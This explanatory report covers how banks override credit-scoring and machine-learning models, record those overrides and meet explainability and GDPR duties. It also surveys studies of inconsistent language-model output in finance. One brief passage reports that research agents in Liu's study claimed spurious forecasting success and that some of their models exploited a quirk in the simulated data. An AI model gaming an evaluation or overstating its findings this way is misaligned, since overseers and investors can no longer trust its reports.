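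Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use some models that fall short of explainability standards if the shortfall is limited and the models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, firms might have to test frequently whether outputs stay stable, monitor the models continuously, install automatic halts for extreme conditions and be ready to stop using the models quickly. They suggest restricting such models to certain exposures, or setting a stricter minimum on the results, when banks use them to calculate the capital they must hold. The standards of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates are stricter for third-party models, which a firm must treat as unfit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand them.

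Reversing every output that a reviewer can't explain would do a lot of damage. If an opaque model makes the right yes-or-no decision in 92 cases out of 100, a reviewer who always reversed it would be wrong in those 92. It is more sensible to set the output aside and have an officer decide without it. But if officers working alone are right in 85 cases, the bank would still make seven more mistakes per hundred than if it followed the model. It might accept those mistakes in return for decisions it can defend.

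Even an implausible output may be right. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors' observation that AI can produce counterintuitive results that still estimate credit exposures better than traditional models do. They also cite a Canadian report's view that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones, so a bank has to measure the accuracy of both rather than assume the complex model is better. An output that is hard to interpret is therefore worth checking, by gathering more evidence, running a second model or referring the case. Whether to reverse it depends on what the check finds.

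### Unexplained refusals under US law

In the United States, a lender can't lawfully refuse consumer credit because of a model output that nobody can explain, however accurate the model is. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them. Telling the applicant that the score was too low, or that the application failed the bank's internal standards, is not enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so a lender that can't identify those factors can't send the accurate notice that a refusal requires. An opaque model can still approve applicants on the terms they requested, because those approvals need no statement of reasons.

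The AI Act's duty to make outputs interpretable mainly concerns how a system is designed. The US rule applies to each refusal, and the EU's separate right to an explanation also applies to individual decisions.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Because these methods use different reference applicants, they could give the nurse different main reasons. Whichever method it uses, the lender may not list a factor that the model didn't use. A lender that relies on SHAP or a similar method therefore needs to show that the attributions are faithful to its model, which makes the limits of these methods a legal risk as well as a technical one.

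An officer can resolve such a case by deciding it afresh. If the officer reads the file and refuses because the nurse's debts are too high for the new salary, the lender can give that reason. The officer can't attach a plausible reason to the model's unexplained refusal afterwards, because the lender would not have acted on that reason.

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms. It concluded that lenders may not use such an algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders would be unwise to base a compliance policy on circulars alone. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, and withdrawing guidance cannot remove it. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners doesn't relax it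 either. The National Law Review reported that the OCC recognises that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

### When the same case gets different answers

A conventional credit model normally returns the same score for the same data. If the nurse's score moves from 9% to 5% overnight, someone has probably changed the data or the model, and the lender can find out which. A language model's output can vary even when neither has changed, because the model builds text one small unit at a time and picks each at random from the likely candidates. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely candidate.

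Even setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the computer processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly altered the calculations. A customer's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the system at the time.

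A firm can look for inconsistency by repeating an input or rewording it, the two approaches in the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025). In an example from the FSB's draft, a firm ran the same query several times, hours or days apart, on a tool that summarised documents. It kept the tool but had a person check every output for accuracy before circulation. The OCC's framework encourages banks to test for different behaviour on similar prompts and suggests they consider requiring suppliers to notify them of material changes. Without such notice, a bank may mistake a supplier's update for random variation.

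How consistent a model appears depends a great deal on what experimenters compare. Khatchadourian and Franco compared whole texts from five models on three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three US banks, summarising information for clients, and writing database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, produced identical text every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. With 16 runs per condition, the true figure for the large model could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but a comparison of five models from different makers can't establish that size is the cause. Identical text is also a stricter test than most lending decisions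 need, because two refusals can be worded differently and still be the same decision.

The later study by Khatchadourian compared decisions. AI agents investigated made-up compliance alerts and chose whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate each one further.

| Model | Alerts | Runs per alert | Alerts with the same decision in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 8 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 8 | 86% |
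| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 3 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 3 | 72% |
| Gemini Pro | 44 | 3 | 68% |
| Gemini Flash | 50 | 3 | 68% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because a model run eight times has more chances to give different answers than one run three times. Khatchadourian illustrates this with a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all k runs agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The study's software also recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't read a decision, so some of the agreement may not come from the models.

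An agent can reach the same decision across runs but act differently. In a second task, on faulty financial data, one agent decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but it called the tool for alerting a person in only one. That difference could matter more than the decision to anyone relying on human oversight.

Consistency also depends on the type of task. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran five finance and accounting tasks 50 times each on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and collected over 3.4 million outputs. The models were almost perfectly consistent at sorting texts into two classes and at judging sentiment, but varied more on complex tasks. Combining the answers from three to five runs made the results much more consistent.

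Average scores are a poor guide to how a model treats individual cases. In *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, three models' average scores for question answering and reasoning had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point over three runs. That stability is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether a particular applicant would get the same answer each time. In a study outside finance, *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two identical runs of GPT-5.4 on 1,131 research records had nearly the same overall accuracy but disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%. If those had been loan applications, the bank's refusal rate would have looked steady while dozens of people got different answers. Both runs also missed the same 40 relevant records, so repetition alone would not have exposed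 those mistakes.

Newer models have the same weaknesses. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast later returns better than the historical average does. When the data had no pattern, four agents reported success in 16% to 44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Liu also ran three of the agents three times on the same patternless data, and all three verdicts matched in 80% of cases for Claude Opus 5.5, 85% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 70% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The agents were more consistent than reliable, so an investor who saw the same forecast three times might place too much confidence in it.

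Wording had a larger effect than chance. In another experiment, Liu added one sentence to the instructions, saying either that earlier research had found a real pattern or that finding one was very unlikely. On the same data, Terra gave positive verdicts 87% of the time with the encouraging sentence and 34% with the discouraging one. Some of Terra's models had exploited a quirk in the simulated data, but a gap of 42 points remained even when Liu counted those runs in the least favourable way. A bank that tests its tool only by repeating one fixed prompt would miss this inconsistency.

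### Ten runs on one loan file

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the nurse's whole file, including the new contract, and recommends approval or refusal. An analyst runs it ten times on the same file, and it recommends approval six times and refusal four times. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis by language models, measures consistency as the share of ten runs that match the most common result. By that measure, the model's consistency on this file is 60%.

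A six-to-four majority is weak evidence for the bank to act on, since ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time. Taking the first answer would make the nurse's loan depend on luck. Rerunning the tool until it recommends approval would be worse, because an officer behind on the month's lending target could get almost any file approved that way.

The officer should instead look for what differs between the runs. All six approvals use the monthly salary of £2,900 in the contract. The four refusals use the average monthly income from six months of statements, which is £1,450 because three of those months were without pay. The runs differ only in which income they use. The officer can check the bank's policy to see which one counts, and call the hospital to confirm that the contract is genuine. Once the hospital confirms it, the officer approves the loan.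 If the bank's system had already recorded one of the refusals as its output, this approval is an override. If it had recorded no output because the runs were split, the officer has used the fallback.

The bank should then change the tool's instructions to state how to treat a signed contract, and run the file again. Ten approvals out of ten would show that the instruction works on this file, but not that the policy is sound. The bank also needs to test the instruction on past loans with known outcomes, because a stricter instruction can reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. When Liu told the agents to report success only if the evidence met a standard statistical threshold, false alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate at finding real patterns dropped from 59% to 6%.

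If the runs use the same figures and still disagree, the file is probably borderline, and more runs won't settle it. The officer can ask for more evidence, run a conventional scoring model as a second opinion, or decide the case without the tool. The lender should set a rule for referring files to an officer before it sees the results, for example by referring any file on which fewer than nine in ten runs agree. If a large share of ordinary files need referral, the tool isn't fit to recommend decisions, and the lender should withdraw it or limit it to summarising documents.

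Running every application ten times may be too much for a busy lender, but fewer runs can make an inconsistent file look consistent. If the AI's answers on a file split six to four in the long run, three runs will all match 28% of the time. For a nine-to-one split, the figure is 73%. A lender could run most files once and a random sample ten times, which would estimate how common inconsistent files are but would not identify all of them.

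### When the case is unlike the data

A scoring model returns a number for almost any applicant, but the number does not show how much data it is based on. If 3,600 of 40,000 similar past borrowers defaulted, the estimated probability of default is 9%, and the true rate for the group is probably between 8.7% and 9.3%. If the data contained only 12 similar borrowers and one of them defaulted, the estimate would be about 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to 38%. An explanation method would divide either score among the inputs in the same way, without showing that the second is much less certain.

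To detect such cases, a lender can check whether each input falls within the range of the training data and count how many similar borrowers those data contain. The range check alone is not enough because ordinary values can combine in unusual ways. For example, many borrowers are 19 and many earn £90,000, but few 19-year-olds earn that much.

Lenders also have to watch for changes across all their applicants. The FSB's draft distinguishes data drift, in which the data behind a model no longer suit current circumstances, from model drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. A lender that starts to attract gig workers may face data drift. If the same kinds of people apply as before but default more often because interest rates have risen, the lender faces model drift, which it can detect only from repayment records some months later, not by comparing applicants with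 the training data. Systems that take in new data almost continuously can develop problems sooner. The International Organization of Securities Commissions warned in a 2026 toolkit that such systems may perform poorly on data unlike those on which they were trained, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*.

The safest response to an unfamiliar case is for the software to withhold the score and refer the application. Similarly, under international guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, an AI system that can't provide enough confidence under new conditions should fail safely or pass the matter to a person. More evidence is especially valuable here because the model has so little data on such cases. For the nurse, an officer might ask for older bank statements that show steady pay before the gap. A second model helps only if its developers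 used different data, because two models built on the same borrowers have the same gaps in their data and their agreement proves little.

If unfamiliar cases are common, a firm may have to withdraw the model or never launch it. The bank in the FSB's draft that postponed its machine-learning model had found, among other faults, that the training data didn't represent the data the model would be used on. A lender can also withdraw a model for only one group. For example, if it starts lending to self-employed people, underwriters can decide those applications by hand while the model continues to handle salaried applicants, until the lender has enough repayment records to build a model that covers both.

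## How banks override a credit rating and record it

Banks were recording human changes to model outputs long before there were laws on AI. Under international standards from the mid-2000s, a bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs (money from shareholders and others that can absorb losses). Supervisors allow this only if the bank controls how its staff override the models. The Saudi central bank, SAMA, told banks in *Overrides* (2006) to identify overrides and track their performance separately. The EU's version of these rules is in its Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013.

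The model assigns each borrower to a grade. Each grade has a probability of default, which goes into the formula for how much capital the bank must hold. For example, a bank might have a €10 million loan to a company, due in two and a half years, on which it would lose 45% if the company defaulted. The standard formula requires about €919,000 of capital if the probability of default is 2%, and about €739,000 if it is 1%. An analyst who moves the company from the 2% grade to the 1% grade frees about €180,000 of capital, although nothing about the company has changed. This gives banks a motive to upgrade borrowers, so supervisors have a reason to check the upgrades.

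### What the EU rules require

Under Article 172(3) of the Regulation, a bank must set out in writing when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who approves such overrides. It must document each override and the person responsible. It must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings performed, including the results for each person who made overrides.

Article 174 requires a bank's model to predict well, have no material biases and use data that represent the bank's actual borrowers. Even if the model meets these standards, the bank must complement it with human judgement that takes account of relevant information the model doesn't use. A bank that banned overrides would have trouble meeting this requirement.

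The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains in its guide to internal models how it applies these articles. The ECB (2025) revised the guide in July 2025 and clarified the use of machine learning. The current edition (ECB, 2026) left the passages on overrides and machine learning unchanged. The guide interprets the law and adds no legal duties.

The EBA's guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), distinguish judgement that the model requires from overrides of its inputs and outputs. Suppose an analyst is rating a furniture maker. If the model requires a grade for the quality of the firm's management, the analyst's grade is an ordinary input. If the analyst thinks the accounts overvalue the factory, substitutes a lower figure and runs the model again, that is an input override.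 If the analyst accepts every input but moves the firm down a grade because its largest customer has just closed, that is an output override. An automatic downgrade for payments more than 30 days late is none of these, because the rule is part of the model.

Input overrides can easily go wrong because a company's figures depend on each other. If a company's factory is worth less, its total assets and its owners' stake are worth less too. The ECB expects analysts to respect these relationships and not to change only the figure that gives the grade they want.

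The ECB's definition of an override is narrower than the everyday one. The officer who approved the nurse's loan went over the bank's 6% limit but did not change the 9% probability of default. The ECB would class this as overruling the bank's policy, not overriding the rating, and the bank would still hold capital against a 9% risk. Even so, the bank should document the case and check how such loans perform. The ECB expects few rating overrides in consumer lending, where information is highly standardised.

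A bank should have an exhaustive list of acceptable justifications for the overrides it allows. It should also cap how many grades staff can move a borrower up and what share of borrowers' ratings they can override. The ECB gives no figures for these caps but wants banks to be stricter about upgrades than downgrades. It also expects a bank to rely more on the model when the model is based on more relevant data.

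A useful record for the furniture maker would show the grade before and after the override, and who proposed and approved it. Without the original grade, nobody could later test whether the change was an improvement. The record would also include evidence that the customer had closed, the customer's share of sales, and why the model had missed the closure. The ECB asks for more detail when the override is larger.

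Changing the override policy can also make the model's estimates wrong. A bank estimates each grade's probability of default partly from past defaults in that grade, including those of borrowers whom analysts put there. If the bank stops analysts from upgrading weak firms into grade 5, future firms in that grade will be safer than past ones, and the old estimate will be too high. The EBA therefore expects banks to analyse such changes when they calibrate their models.

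### Overriding a machine-learning model

The ECB's section on machine learning covers models that are harder to explain because they have many parameters and complex relationships between inputs and outputs. It does not cover simpler methods that lenders have long used, such as logistic regression. A bank has to justify the extra complexity, for example by showing that the model performs better. Explanations should be robust, accurate and useful enough for a reviewer to act on, for example by overriding the rating.

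Anyone who overrides such a model should first consider the available explanation tools and understand in depth what drove the rating. This helps avoid double counting. If a model has 300 inputs, its rating may already reflect the furniture maker's loss of its customer, through falling payments into the firm's bank account. An analyst who then downgrades the firm for losing the customer counts the loss twice. The ECB therefore wants the record to describe the information that the model lacked and why it matters.

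The ECB also advises banks to record which explanation tools the analyst considered. If many bad overrides were based on the same misleading tool, the bank can stop using it.

The ECB says banks should measure how much human judgement adds to the rating's accuracy, separately for input and output overrides. It bases this on the European Commission's 2022 technical standards for supervisors who assess banks' models. It treats too many overrides, or a build-up of poorly justified ones, as a strong sign that the model is badly designed, and particularly that it may be too complex. This is a reasonable starting point, but analysts may also override a sound model because they don't understand it or don't trust it.

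These models may also come under the AI Act, even though its preamble makes an exception for capital calculations. Banks can use their own ratings to calculate capital requirements only if the ratings also play an essential role in approving credit, and the ECB points out that the Act could affect the models through that role. A model that rates individual borrowers for both purposes might therefore have to meet two sets of rules on human oversight.

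### Low-side and high-side overrides

Consumer lenders usually rely less on grades than on a cutoff score. On most scorecards a higher score means a safer applicant, and the lender approves applicants above the cutoff. In a low-side override, the lender approves someone below the cutoff, and in a high-side override, it refuses someone above it. The nurse's approval was a low-side override because the bank's risk limit works as a cutoff.

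The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), also known as Bulletin 1997-24, gave the standard American advice on these terms. It defined the high-side rate as refusals above the cutoff divided by all applicants above it, and the low-side rate as approvals below the cutoff divided by all applicants below it. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, of whom 7,000 score above the cutoff and 3,000 below. If officers refuse 210 of the first group and approve 150 of the second, the high-side rate is 3% and the low-side rate is 5%. The overall override rate of 3.6% would hide this difference between the two groups.

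The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates and to track overrides by reason. It recognised three kinds of reason: a special bank policy for certain applications, information that the model lacked, such as the nurse's contract, and intuition, or "gut feeling". Banks were to measure how each kind performed and phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective. The OCC accepted that override rates might rise for a while when a bank replaced human decisions with a scorecard that its staff did not yet trust.

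Some lenders made their override rates look low by using a band instead of a single cutoff. They sent applicants who scored from 190 to 210 to an analyst and left them out of the count. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below 210, of whom 300 are in the band. Analysts approve 150 of those 300, and 14 of the 700 below the band. The lender would report a low-side override rate of 2% (14 of 700). The OCC considered this inappropriate and wanted lenders to count from the top of the band, which gives 16.4% (164 of 1,000). It makes sense to report both figures, because the system made no decision on the 300 for analysts to override, but applicants near the cutoff are the most important ones to test a scorecard on.

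Overrides also create a risk of discrimination, because officers may make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others, so that applicants with the same score can get different answers. The OCC's examiners looked for this by comparing applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from protected groups who had similar scores. A lender that keeps detailed records only of its approvals could not defend itself against such a comparison.

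The OCC rescinded the 1997 bulletin on 17 April 2026, when it issued its current guidance on model risk (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve). Lenders can still use the two rates, and fair-lending law still applies to the exceptions they make. A bank comparing its rate with another lender's should check how each calculated it, because methods varied even in 1997.

### How to tell whether an override was right

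An override rate measures how often staff overrule a model, but not whether they were right. A bank can check this by comparing the default rate of overridden loans with that of other loans that had the same model score. The scores have to match because staff may override mostly risky loans, which would default more often anyway.

Suppose a model puts 1,000 companies in a grade with a 2% probability of default. Analysts leave 800 there, downgrade 120 and upgrade 80. The bank lends to all of them, and a year later it counts the defaults:

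| Analysts' decision | Companies | Probability of default in final grade | Defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 800 | 2% | 16 | 2.0% |
| Downgraded | 120 | 4% | 6 | 5.0% |
| Upgraded | 80 | 1% | 2 | 2.5% |

The downgrades look well judged. If those 120 companies had really had a 2% risk of default, six or more defaults would have occurred only about 3% of the time. The upgraded companies defaulted slightly more often than those the analysts left alone, which suggests that the upgrades were unjustified. But this is uncertain, because with only two defaults among 80 companies, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 8.7%.

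The ECB also asks whether overrides improve a rating's discriminatory power, meaning its ability to rank risky borrowers below safe ones. To measure this, the bank can pair every company that defaulted with every company that didn't, and calculate the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the worse grade, counting ties as half. Before the overrides, all 1,000 companies had the same grade, so the result is 50%, no better than chance. After the overrides, it is 56%. With only the downgrades, it would be 57%. On these figures, the analysts' judgement helped overall, but the upgrades slightly reduced the benefit. If overrides don't consistently improve accuracy, the ECB expects the bank to tighten its criteria.

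The Regulation's person-by-person analysis is harder to do well. If 20 analysts made these 200 overrides, each would have made about ten, and most would see no defaults among their cases in a year. An analyst with one default could be careless or unlucky, so the bank would need several years of records before it could fairly praise or retrain anyone on this basis.

Reason codes, the short labels officers attach to each override, can help sooner. If officers cite a new permanent job after a gap in work for 60 of the 150 low-side overrides in the consumer example, the scorecard probably lacks a field for employment contracts. The ECB recommends this kind of analysis because a recurring reason may justify changing the model. The codes must be specific, because a lender will learn very little if its officers choose "other" half the time.

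Overrides that approve or refuse a loan are harder to judge than those that change a grade, because the bank gets repayment records only from people it lends to. For low-side overrides, it can see how the 150 approved applicants repaid, but the other 2,850 below the cutoff got no loans, so the bank has no other borrowers with the same scores to compare with the 150. It can instead compare their repayment with the model's prediction. Even if they repay well, this doesn't show that the cutoff is too strict, because officers chose them for their strengths.

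For high-side overrides, the bank has no repayment records because it refused the applicants. Suppose the model predicted that 3% of the 210 refused applicants would default. If the officers had no insight beyond the model's, they turned away about 204 good customers to avoid six bad ones. If they had excellent insight, most of the 210 would have defaulted and the refusals saved the bank a lot of money. The bank's records look the same in both cases. An officer can therefore refuse too many people for years without anyone noticing, whereas every bad approval eventually appears as a default.

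Some lenders have paid to fill this gap. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* reports that a few large lenders briefly approved all applicants, giving low credit limits to those they would normally have refused. A cheaper option is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom officers want to refuse. Either way, the lender makes some loans it expects to go bad in order to gather evidence. Small limits also make that evidence less reliable, since someone who repays £300 might not have repaid £15,000. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether overrides are profitable.

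### When an algorithm can predict the overrides

If reviewers base overrides on things only they know, software should struggle to predict those overrides. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this on 37,449 ratings that a large US commercial bank gave to 4,414 companies between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each company from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky), and a manager then set the final rating.

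The managers departed from the scorecard far more than the ECB's approach suggests is healthy. They changed 45% of the ratings, 28% towards more risk and 17% towards less. About a quarter of all ratings moved by two steps or more, and a few went from 7 to 13. Harding and Vasconcelos attribute the tilt towards caution to incentives, since these managers were judged on the risk the bank took, while other staff were responsible for finding new business. Managers intervened even more than these percentages show, because they could also alter balance-sheet figures before the scorecard used them, and the data don't include those changes.

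Harding and Vasconcelos then trained algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings from the scorecard rating, the companies' accounts and other information in the bank's files. The best was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 500 decision trees. It matched the manager's exact rating 96% of the time. Copying the scorecard rating would have matched 55% of the time, so the algorithm also predicted most of the managers' adjustments.

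This suggests that the managers had little private knowledge. If they had often acted on unrecorded site visits or conversations, the algorithm should have got many of those ratings wrong. The bank's files did contain some softer judgements, such as how a company's leaders had coped with hard times, but these seem to have added little, since removing both them and categories such as industry reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The managers seem to have been mostly reweighing figures, which a better scorecard could have done.

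However, the test may have made the managers look more predictable than they were. The bank rated each company eight or nine times on average, and some more than 50 times. Harding and Vasconcelos tested the algorithm on ratings left out of its training data, but they don't report keeping the same company from appearing in both the training and test data. The algorithm may therefore have been trained on one rating of a company and tested on another with almost the same accounts. If a manager had downgraded the company after a worrying visit, the algorithm could repeat the downgrade without any information about the visit. A fairer test would use only companies absent from the training data.

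A predictable adjustment is not necessarily correct. Harding and Vasconcelos did not examine whether the managers' changes improved on the scorecard, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults. The bank should build the adjustments into the scorecard if they were right and stop making them if they were wrong, since an algorithm that copied wrong adjustments would repeat the same mistakes faster. Harding and Vasconcelos suggest that the bank might process loans more quickly and cheaply without managers, with very similar results. That may be true of routine cases, but the algorithm missed 4% of the ratings, or about 1,500, and any private knowledge the managers had most likely affected those.

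They also conclude that a few managers accounted for many of the differences from the algorithm's predictions. The evidence for this is weak, because only 14 of the 328 managers differed from the average at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 16. There is stronger evidence that the managers seem to have become more predictable over time. Algorithms trained on each year separately matched 91% of the ratings in 2010 and 96% in 2018. The managers may have come to rely more on the scorecard, or the scorecard may have improved.

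### Adjusting a whole portfolio

Banks also use models to estimate the losses they should expect on their loans, and they set money aside in their accounts to cover those losses. The expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount owed. For £1 billion of loans with a 3% probability of default and a 60% loss on each default, the expected loss is £18 million. Managers can override this figure with an overlay on all or part of the portfolio.

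The COVID-19 pandemic showed why banks might need to override a model's rating. In the United States, unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. A model trained on earlier recessions would have predicted a surge in defaults. But governments supported the incomes of many people who couldn't work, and lenders let many customers postpone payments, so the rise in unemployment didn't lead to the usual rise in defaults. Models could also underestimate risk. A customer on a payment holiday had no missed payments on record and might have looked safe, even if they couldn't pay once the holiday ended.

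A uniform overlay can fix a model that understates every borrower's risk by about the same proportion, but not one that has become worse at ranking borrowers. The OCC's 1997 bulletin gives an example in which applicants with a score of 200 used to include 60 good borrowers for every bad one and now include only 30. If the odds have halved at every score, the model still ranks borrowers correctly, and roughly doubling every probability of default would fix it. If the odds have worsened more at some scores than at others, so that high scores no longer indicate much less risk than low ones, the ranking has deteriorated.

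The pandemic did some of the second kind of damage, because a restaurant with a perfect payment record could suddenly be a worse risk than a supermarket with a patchy one. Suppose £100 million of the bank's £1 billion is in loans to restaurants and hotels, and managers raise the probability of default on those loans from 3% to 12%. The expected loss on the whole portfolio rises from £18 million to £23.4 million. The managers could reach the same total by adding 30% to every loan's expected loss, but they would then set aside only £2.3 million for the restaurants and hotels instead of £7.2 million. The bank's lending staff would also have no warning about which loans had become riskier.

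Overlays are harder to check afterwards than changes to individual ratings. The 200 overrides in the earlier example gave the bank 200 outcomes to compare with those of 800 unchanged companies. An overlay is one judgement about many loans in the same economy, and there may be no similar loans without an overlay to compare them with. If losses turn out lower than the overlay implied, the managers may have been too cautious, or government support may have lasted longer than anyone could have known. The managers should therefore record at the start their reasons for the overlay and the evidence that would lead them to remove it, such as six months of normal payments after payment holidays end. The ECB lets banks base their loss allowances on the same estimates as their capital, but expects them to justify and document any significant differences.

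Replacing the model takes longer. The OCC estimated that a new scoring model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, and that up to two years could pass before a lender knew which new borrowers were good. A model built on data from 2020 could also wrongly treat job loss as having little effect on repayment, because mass unemployment coincided with few defaults in those data. The bank's developers have to decide whether to leave those months out, and their decision will affect every score the new model produces.

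## When a customer can demand a human decision

The overrides described so far began when someone inside the firm noticed a problem, but a customer can start one too. If a bank's system refuses the nurse's loan online and no officer opens the file, the contract for the permanent post can't change the decision unless the nurse can get a person to read it. EU data protection law has given people a limited right to demand this since 2018, and EU consumer credit law widened that right on 20 November 2026. The UK has loosened its version, and California has written detailed rules that hardly apply to consumer lending.

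### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that machines make about people. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) identified three conditions for the article to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

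The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most trouble. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an employee's click is not enough to make a decision human. Otherwise, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having someone click through its automated decisions. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A loan refusal therefore falls outside Article 22 if an officer reads the applicant's contract before deciding, but not if the officer just confirms 400 refusals a day from a list.

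Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so a bank can break it even if no customer objects. The three exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the customer's explicit consent. Lenders tend to favour the contract exception, though "necessary" is open to argument. A lender can argue that people couldn't answer 50,000 online applications a month in reasonable time, but would struggle to argue that about 50.

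A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same. Article 22 does not specify who the reviewer should be or how long they should spend on the file, but another article normally gives the bank a month to tell the customer what it has done about the request.

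Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company can't use it to challenge a refused loan. Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, it can cover fraud checks, because an automatic freeze on someone's account would probably count as a significant effect. According to the GDPR's preamble, laws may authorise automated fraud monitoring, but only with safeguards that include human intervention.

### When the score is itself the decision

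SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

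Under that argument, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of an automated decision, because it hadn't made one. The lender might owe her an explanation but couldn't give it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

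In December 2023 the Court ruled that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated the scores automatically, so nobody disputed the second condition. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers with poor scores a loan in almost all cases.

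Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency, and 1,000 people with poor scores apply to each. At the first bank, officers refuse 990 of them. At the second, officers read the files and refuse 700. The first bank draws strongly on the score, so the agency's scoring of its applicants falls under Article 22. The agency can argue that the second bank's officers make the decisions themselves. The Court set no refusal rate above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on the score. The same calculation can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how a bank uses it, which the agency doesn't control.

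The Court's test concerns how much the score determines the result, and even an accurate score can determine it completely. All 990 may have been bad risks, and the first bank's officers may have had good reasons to agree with the score. To show that its officers really decide, the bank would still need records of what else they considered, including cases in which they approved someone with a poor score.

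Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that any involvement by bank staff didn't matter, because they followed the scores in almost every case. This goes a little further than the ruling, which classified the agency's scoring and did not examine how the staff worked, but the warning is sensible. If officers at a bank with its own model refuse nearly everyone over the risk limit without looking at anything else, a court would probably treat those refusals as automated. The bank would then need one of the three exceptions and a working process for customers to reach a human reviewer.

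Credit agencies have more difficulty qualifying for an exception because they usually have no contract with the people they score. German law regulates the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law validly authorised agencies to produce them, and the CJEU sent the case back for that court to decide, Michalsons reported. In Austria, the data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that the agency KSV1870 had broken Article 22 with automated scoring that led an energy supplier to reject a consumer, according to PPC Land. The authority also immediately restricted the agency's processing.

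### The explanation that a customer is owed

A customer who doesn't know why the system refused them can do little with a right to contest the refusal. The CJEU addressed this problem in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

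The Court said in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, as the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points out.

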